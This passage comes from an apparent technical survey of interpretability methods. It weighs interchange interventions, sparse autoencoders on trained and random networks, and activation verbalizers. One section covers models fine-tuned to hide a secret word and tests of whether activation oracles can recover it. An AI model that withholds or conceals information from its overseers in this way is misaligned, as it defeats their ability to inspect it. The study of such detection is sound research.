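The assumption about distinct activations is realistic for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost never share activations, and Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with random weights.

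### Maps that gradient descent can find

The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a map by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. These networks are nonlinear but easy to invert, and extra layers or hidden units make them more flexible. The IIA figures below come from held-out data unless stated otherwise.

On the equality task, rotations again gave much lower IIA at the third layer than at the first, while nonlinear maps gave close to perfect IIA at all three layers. The drop therefore depended on the choice of map, although the rotation results alone would usually be taken to show that the network represents the two equalities early on and then loses them. The most complex map also reached more than 80 percent IIA on a network with random weights. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar accuracy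 to the more complex ones.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The formulas

(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the steps of the first formula in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold those of the second formula. At that layer, rotations gave the correct algorithm a perfect IIA in both networks, and gave the wrong one about 75 percent in one network and 65 percent in the other. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm scored as well as the correct one, or very nearly. The extra capacity had removed a distinction that the rotations drew correctly.

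Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

Only the 160M and 410M parameter models learn this task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these small models' activations end up concentrated in a few directions after training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs.

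They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every step they tested, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The complexity of the map needed for a good alignment is therefore informative about the model, even though the best achievable IIA is not. *Pareto Probing* plots the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy for probes.

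These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. A random model can't solve it, and an alignment map can't change that, because when the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its usual guess. A perfect IIA on such a model can only come from how the map handles mixtures of different inputs. An IIA well above the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign, and papers should report both figures together. Sutter and colleagues report that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

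### Memorised names and computed equalities

One reply is that the map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting. The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and give an example. One of their candidate algorithms for the equality task copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Its IIA stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. When the nonlinear map, a reversible network, was trained on 1.28 million examples, its IIA was below 55 percent even on the training data. When it was trained on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99 percent of them. If its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees a perfect map for this algorithm, but a reversible network of that size could only memorise a small set of examples.

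The results on Pythia also depended on memorization. The main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for the 410M model, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the random version. On the trained version, the nonlinear map still achieved perfect alignment and the rotation still did reasonably well. Splitting the data by name therefore serves the same purpose here as splitting by word type does for probes.

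Memorisation doesn't explain the equality task, though. The objects there are random vectors, so the test objects are all new and a lookup table would be useless. The nonlinear map still exceeded 80 percent on a random network, so it must have learned a general rule, probably by comparing the objects itself. Testing on new inputs of the same kind can reveal that a map memorises, but it can't reveal that the map is computing the variable itself.

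Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the fullest reply so far. They accept the theorem and place it in an old philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if "implementing" a computation is defined loosely, almost any physical object implements almost any program. Later philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object's causes and effects to match the program's. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough if any map is allowed.

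A circuit for the equality task with two internal wires illustrates the difficulty. One wire records whether w equals x, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither records whether y equals z. But y equals z exactly when the two wires have the same value, so one can redescribe the circuit as containing both equalities. Interventions on the redescribed circuit then work as the natural algorithm predicts, though some require rewiring the original circuit, not just setting a value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between a model and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the model represents each variable.

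Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the natural algorithm, but they deny that the algorithm is therefore a good explanation of it. They think a good explanation should predict what a system does in untested situations, including after further training. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also be able to solve it when arrows replace the faces. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would answer variants of a task.

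Testing the map on inputs that differ in kind from those used to fit it is more demanding than measuring held-out accuracy. It is also more useful, because there is no reason to expect a map that computes the answer itself to succeed and fail on the same inputs as the model. But the test doesn't specify how different the new inputs should be. Geiger, Harding and Icard also understate the problem when they say that reversible networks couldn't learn the maps the theorem describes. These networks couldn't learn the map for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they did align several other algorithms with random models.

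### Are linear maps safe?

The theorem doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, and in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, rotations followed what the networks had learned much more closely than nonlinear maps did. They tend to see this as evidence that models encode variables linearly, but say they can't justify the inference formally. It would be circular to use rotations on the assumption that variables are encoded linearly, and then cite the rotations' success as evidence for that assumption.

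Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both encodes nonlinearly and uses, but small recurrent networks provide examples. In one, a vector's direction stores a symbol and the vector's order of magnitude stores the symbol's position in a sequence. A researcher who allows only rotations of the activations would miss such a variable.

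Fitting a rotation doesn't guarantee a high IIA. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. It fitted a rotation to each of two versions of a language model using 1,024 pairs of problems, and learned the size of the subspace as well. On 64 new pairs, swapping the carry produced the predicted answer once in one version (1.6 percent) and eight times in the other (12.5 percent). These low scores don't show that the models lack a carry variable, because it might be nonlinear, lie at another layer or need more training pairs to find.

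Other researchers are moving towards more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which methods for locating variables in language models were scored by IIA. The best method added a nonlinear network to distributed alignment search and beat the standard version. The organisers warn that such maps are highly expressive and that the variables they find need further validation. Ranking methods by IIA alone favours the most flexible map, just as ranking probes by accuracy favours the most flexible probe. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses rotations, still takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues' results on random models show that this inference needs at least a comparison with an untrained model.

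### Control tasks for interventions

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can be adapted to interventions. Sutter and colleagues credit Arora, Jurafsky and Potts with doing this in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of intervention methods on linguistic tasks. In general, such a control keeps the inputs and the swaps but replaces the predicted outputs with arbitrary, consistent ones. For example, if swapping the grammatical number of a subject should change "walks" to "walk", the control might require a change from "dog" to "seven". There is no reason to expect the model to connect grammatical number with those words. If a new map of the same type can still produce them, that type of map's success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

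A probe must find the property in the activations, but an alignment map used to intervene can also succeed by pushing the activations towards any output the later layers can produce. The control measures both abilities together. But like selectivity for probes, it doesn't rule out a map that computes the real variable and is bad at computing arbitrary ones. Fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the model helps detect that case, as the equality task showed.

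### Can a swap work through the wrong pathway?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2024) describes another problem with interventions on subspaces, one that can arise without a nonlinear map. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

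A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the activations contain two perpendicular unit vectors, u and d. Direction u tracks the property of interest, but the later layers don't use it. Direction d affects the output. The base and source activations have the same component along d, but the source is 2 units further along u.

| Direction swapped | Change along u | Change along d | Does the output change? |
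|---|---|---|---|
| u only | 2 | 0 | No |
| d only | 0 | 0 | No |
| (u + d)/√2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Both u and d | 2 | 0 | No |

Swapping along the diagonal between u and d moves the activation along d by half of the difference in u. The output then changes according to the property, although no ordinary run uses d to convey that property. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that have the predicted effect on the output, so it could find this diagonal.

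Wu and colleagues, who also include Geiger, replied in the same year. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions rather than a basic flaw, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) also make this second point.

In the example, the diagonal is a cause in the sense that intervening on it changes the output, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to control the model. But the model does not convey the property along the diagonal when nobody intervenes. Researchers can test whether a model normally uses a direction this way by checking whether the components that affect the output vary in ordinary runs, or by swapping a larger subspace that contains the direction. In the example, the effect disappears when the swap covers both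 u and d.

### Erasing a property

Some methods delete a property instead of swapping it. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the property and removes the direction the classifier relies on. It repeats this on what is left until a new classifier can no longer predict the property. If the model then behaves differently, the researcher concludes that the model was using the property.

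The conclusion again depends on a fitted classifier. If the classifier predicts parts of speech by recognising words, erasing its directions also removes information about the words, which may be why the model gets worse. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from deletion alone, but not how much comes from losing the words. Erasure can also miss information the model uses, because linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces, as it did with chemical composition in the study of molecules and materials. A model whose behaviour survives the erasure may still be using those traces.

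## Do sparse autoencoders score well on networks that have learned nothing?

Probes and alignment maps learn from labels that researchers supply, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns only to rebuild a target model's activations from a few features, which researchers then examine. It therefore can't learn a task from labels, but it can still produce impressive results that depend little on what the target model learned.

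### Training and scoring

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few features are present at a time.

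A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder turns x into z, a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions, one per latent, weighted by the latents' values. These directions form the autoencoder's dictionary. Training reduces

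loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active latents. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token. In both versions, the loss doesn't measure what the latents mean or how the target model uses the activations.

A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers score them automatically. They collect passages that strongly activate a latent and ask a language model to explain what the passages have in common. A second language model, the judge, uses the explanation to predict where the latent activates in other passages. In "detection" scoring, the judge predicts which passages contain a token that activates the latent. In "fuzzing", researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge predicts whether the latent activates on the marked tokens.

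A score's meaning depends on the test passages. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 passages per latent, 10 of them random. If the latent fires on none of the random ones, a judge that always predicts "doesn't fire" is right 71 percent of the time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adds that such scores don't separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the latent.

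### How a dictionary can describe the text

Each layer of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 activations per token. An autoencoder with 64 times as many latents has 262,144, about five for every token in the model's vocabulary. It has room for a separate latent for each vocabulary token, and to learn them it needs only activations that differ from token to token, which a random network also provides. The language model that writes the explanations is given the passages, so it can supply a token's meaning even if the target model has learned nothing about it.

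Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show why random weights preserve this kind of structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Ds, where s is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)s

The directions are new, but the same few entries of s are active, so an autoencoder can learn the columns of WD as its dictionary. Random layers may also create sparse structure. When Gaussian noise was passed through a random two-layer network, an autoencoder could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as it could for data that started out sparse. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

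In 2023, Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders over stronger dictionary learning methods, partly because they worried that those methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the target model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a layer of the model, so they expected it to have similar power. Limiting the autoencoder's power restricts which features it can extract, but not what share of them merely respond to particular words.

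### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 100 million tokens of text, 64 latents per activation and 32 active latents per token. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
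| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | Original values before training | Original values before training |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

In the noise control, a word has no consistent embedding, so nothing in the activations identifies it.

For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and scored them by fuzzing. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The smallest random models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased. Trained and random models were also broadly closer to each other than to the noise control on measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance (the share of variation in the activations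 that the autoencoder reproduces).

A small dictionary can also score well. On Pythia-1B, one autoencoder had only 4,096 latents, far fewer than the vocabulary size, with four active per token. It was clearly worse at reconstruction, but its interpretability scores were similar to those of the larger autoencoders on trained and random models. Having enough latents to cover every word therefore only partly explains the high scores. A small dictionary can score well if each latent has an easy pattern, because the average score doesn't include what the dictionary leaves out.

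The sampled latents show how easy the patterns can be. In the step-0 model, one latent fired on "trainers" whether the word meant sports coaches, shoes or medical simulators. In a re-randomised model, another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation missed this pattern and described people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, one latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

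Heap and colleagues proposed a measure of how abstract a latent is. They take the passages that activate it most, work out what share of its total activation falls on each token, and compute the entropy of these shares. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "trainers" and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight different tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

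Entropy can't measure abstractness by itself, because the noise control had consistently high entropy even though its latents made no sense. Plotting entropy against the interpretability score for each latent in Pythia-6.9B was more informative. In the random models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. The trained model also had latents that fired on many tokens but had good explanations. Averaging over all latents hid this difference.

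The measure can also fail to show whether a latent depends on context. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about money has an entropy of 0, and so does one that fires on every "bank", even though only the first depends on the surrounding words.

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-layer model with random weights, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They found many single-token latents but couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The commenter suggested that trained and random networks score similarly because "activates on this token" is the easiest explanation for a language model to write and test. The entropy results support this suggestion.

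### The comparison in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with tests that use labels. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of two versions of Pythia-1B: the trained model and the model at step 0, before any training.

| Test | What it measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a probe can predict a concept from a few latents | Trained, clearly |
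| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents for one concept, such as gender, corrects a biased classifier of another, such as profession | Trained, clearly |
| Automatic interpretability | Whether a judge can predict where latents fire, by detection | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off latents for one class harms only that class's probe | Random |

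Part of the clear lead on sparse probing comes from the activations themselves. A probe on the activations, without an autoencoder, scored 94 percent on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one. This is the familiar gap between a probe and its untrained baseline, and an autoencoder on the trained model starts with that advantage. However, the autoencoders on the random model did about as well as single activations or worse, so they had not isolated the labeled concepts.

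Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the random model's higher score on targeted probe perturbation, because its probes start from a lower accuracy. That makes the scores hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the random model scores higher. A less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, which by itself would lower the random model's score. The reason may be that probes on the random model rely on a few telltale words, such as "dentist", each with its own latent. Switching off those latents would then harm one probe without affecting the others.

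The tests themselves may also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed four autoencoders through training on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents switched off, scores for targeted probe perturbation fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder would score higher than a trained one. The same happened with spurious correlation removal, and Chanin recommends using neither test. This weakens the evidence on both sides, since spurious correlation removal had favoured the trained Pythia model. That leaves sparse probing as the best evidence that the two sets of autoencoders differ.

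### Randomising the autoencoder

The experiments on Pythia randomised the target model and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept a trained target model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, to test how much the autoencoder's score depends on what it learns.

The first test used artificial data whose true features were known. Each example was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. So an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations fairly well even when most of the features it has learned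 are wrong.

For real activations, they used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

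The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which limit the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. They have 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. Each figure is an average over three runs. The figures for the frozen decoder and frozen encoder use the better of two random initialisations.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
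|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automatic interpretability, where guessing gives 0.5, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder came close on editing but lagged on probing, and the frozen decoder did the opposite. In their significance tests, across two models and three layers, the fully trained autoencoder was better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30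 on causal editing. Still, the baselines show that an autoencoder can get much of a typical score without a fully learned dictionary.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but it can get much closer than a random direction would. The encoder can also learn freely. The baseline's high scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder can score well after learning almost nothing.

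The frozen encoder is the stricter test of automatic interpretability, since the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still notable for random directions, but these directions are applied to activations from a trained model, so some of the structure comes from Gemma's training.

Causal editing also has a capacity confound. The test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Researchers choose which latents to replace by training a mask on examples of the desired answers. This training can find a useful combination among the 73,728 directions even if no single direction means anything, much as fitting a rotation can in an interchange intervention.

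The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder baseline had collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and chance accuracy on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored only 0.527. Edits hardly worked with any of the dictionaries on that model, so their similar scores are little evidence about the dictionaries themselves.

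Noise accounts for some of the other near-ties. For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin estimates that two single runs on a Gemma autoencoder must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The best baseline in the table trails by 0.029, which is below that threshold. Averaging over runs helps, and so does using more datasets. In a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

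Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, discusses these results and concludes that existing tools can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a matched baseline. The significance tests above contradict this for explained variance and for most of the other comparisons. Noël's own experiment examines another common test, in which researchers switch off a latent and measure how much the model's predictions change. They usually do this at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, two of them soft-frozen, and compared them in pairs. On average, only 13.9 percent of latents fired most strongly at the same token in both autoencoders of a pair.

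Measuring all six autoencoders at the same tokens removed nearly all the apparent differences in which latents matter more. Across the 93 latents in that comparison, which fire in all six autoencoders, the importance rankings from the soft-frozen dictionaries were similar to those from the others. This fits the view that a soft-frozen dictionary learns much of what an unrestricted one does.

### Weak metrics or real features of the input?

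The Pythia results may mean that the metrics are weak and give high scores to dictionaries that capture nothing of interest. Or the autoencoders may be right, since a random transformer does carry the identity of each word, and a latent for "trainers" describes that correctly. A trained transformer must also represent each word's identity, so it should have similar latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents from five models and finds that latents for single vocabulary items are concentrated in the first layer.

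The readings are compatible, since a latent for one word can accurately describe the activations without being evidence that the model learned anything. The metrics are misleading when researchers use a high average as evidence of learned concepts, because the average doesn't separate word latents from the rest.

A direct test would compare the judge's predictions with those of a lookup table that predicts each latent's activation from the current token alone. The score would be how much the written explanation improves on the table. If explanations help for the trained model but not for the random one, the usual averages obscure a real difference between the models. If they help for neither, the latents in both mostly respond to particular tokens. Some latents in Pythia-6.9B fire on many tokens and still have good explanations, which suggests that explanations would help more for the trained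 model.

Another approach is to study properties that no single token reveals. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful concept such as a knight fork depends on the whole position, so a list of moves is a poor substitute for it.

Neither test shows whether the model uses the autoencoder's latents. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer by measuring how latents depend on one another. They train one autoencoder on the input to a feed-forward block and another on its output, and measure how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. The loss penalises these dependencies, which pushes the autoencoders towards latents that depend on only a few others. On Pythia models, the dependencies were far sparser in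 trained transformers than in re-randomised ones.

Random networks also preserve the words in the input, so that alone would not explain the gap. The gap indicates that training organises the computation between latents, although sparse links don't show that any particular latent has the meaning given in its explanation. To test a word latent such as "trainers", one could switch it off in the trained model and check whether predictions about shoes or coaching change more than after an equally large change in a random direction. If they do, the model uses the word's identity there, and the latent is a feature of the model as well as of the text.

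## When a language model describes activations, whose knowledge is it reporting?

Some methods give activations to a language model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in words. A verbalizer can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe, but it is also the most flexible instrument, because its weights already store a great deal of knowledge about the world.

Suppose an activation vector encodes only the words "United States". A probe starts with random weights, so it can't output "dollar" unless its training labels connect the two. A verbalizer asked about the currency can supply "dollar" from its own weights, whether or not the target model had retrieved that fact. Control tasks can't measure this, because they use random labels to test what an instrument can learn during fitting, and the fact was in the verbalizer's weights before fitting began.

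### From patching to autoencoders

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) introduced a method that doesn't require training a verbalizer. The researcher runs the target model on a text and saves one activation vector, such as the one for the last word of "Alexander the Great". They then run a language model, often the target model itself, on a new prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", replace the activations at X with the saved vector, and let the model continue. Vectors from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

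The new prompt doesn't contain the original text, so anything specific to that text must come from the vector. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the replacement can add information, so the description may include facts the vector didn't contain.

In LatentQA, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a proprietary language model writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as a persona, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. The verbalizer then learns to produce each answer from the question and the target model's activations.

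Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their oracles also answer yes-or-no questions about a text and predict the words just before or after the activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model whose prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the second layer, the method changes the oracle's own activations h at the placeholder to

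h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

This adds the direction of v, scaled to the length of h.

Natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations without training questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic and present them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each autoencoder starts as two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbalizer, which turns an activation vector h into a description z. The other becomes the reconstructor, which turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − ĥ‖². As with sparse autoencoders, researchers report reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained, which is 1 when reconstruction is perfect.

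Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Claude Opus 4.5 first reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both copies train on these guesses. This typically brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

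### Does the verbalizer need the activations?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalizers on six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each served as both target model and verbalizer. As an input baseline, the same model received the original text and the question without activations. The table shows average accuracy.

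| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer tuned on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes came last despite generous scoring. It produced one answer for each layer that could receive the vector, and got credit if any of them was right.

The tuned verbalizer needed the activations to identify the country in the question, so its tie with the text-only baseline on Llama doesn't show that it ignored them. But these questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that reports the target model's knowledge from one that recovers the country's name from the activations and answers from its own knowledge.

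To test whether the activations contain enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct texts from layer 15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which received no activations.

| Question | Original text | Tuned verbalizer, layer 15 | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
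| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The reconstructed text worked as well as the original, so a verbalizer could score this well just by recovering the words. The verbalizer was ahead on both questions about athletes, although Li and colleagues say that reconstruction always beats a verbalizer limited to the same layer. That lead could come from something Llama had computed by layer 15, or from the verbalizer's training to answer briefly, since only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

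### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues also created situations in which the target model and the verbalizer had learned different facts. They invented people with six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names. The tuned verbalizer, which had not trained on the biographies, named the right country 72 percent of the time.

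When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, this figure fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the new target model had learned. Most of the 72 percent therefore probably came from the verbalizer's own associations with the names.

The last version used invented names and invented attributes, so stereotypes couldn't help. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

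| Which model had learned the facts | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Both methods did at least as well when the target model had never learned the facts. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would score zero in the last row. That standard is a little too strict, because the verbalizer had trained on data with at most ten possible answers per attribute and could guess some correctly. But its answers evidently didn't depend on what the target model had learned.

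The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it on a particular prompt. When both models knew the facts, a linear probe on the target model's activations averaged only 0.25 on people it hadn't trained on. So it is unclear how much information about the facts any method could have found in the activations.

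### Secrets that are not in the text

Activation oracles provide evidence that verbalizers can report more than the input text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. They had trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, and the prompts didn't contain the word. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

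*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used the same task with four oracles, which named the word between 22 and 43 percent of the time. Without activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time. Any accuracy above that must come from the activations.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. The secret is an ordinary word that the oracle can already express, and retrieving it helps the target model respond to a request for a hint. A prompt about an invented person, however, may not make the target model retrieve that person's favourite food.

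Secret-word tests still need a check for chance matches. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of models that were hiding a different word. This was rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40 percent of such descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B, so a high success rate on "book" is weak evidence that the descriptions reveal the hidden word.

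A verbalizer can also help with information that is in the text but that the target model reports poorly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. As with any input baseline, the verbalizer's advantage therefore depends on how strong the baseline is.

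### What reconstruction constrains

Natural language autoencoders reward descriptions that carry information a particular reconstructor can use to rebuild the activation. This seems to discourage invention, since a false description should make the activation harder to reconstruct. But the reward doesn't require every statement to be true, or the description to mention what the target model computed.

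The reconstructor can fill in much of what a description leaves out. It is built from the target model's layers, up to the one that produced the activation. If the description quotes the input, the reconstructor can process the quotation much as the target model did and arrive at a similar vector. The description then gets a high reward without describing any of that processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found that descriptions sometimes quote the input. Full copying was impossible in their setup because descriptions were limited to under 500 tokens and inputs could be longer.

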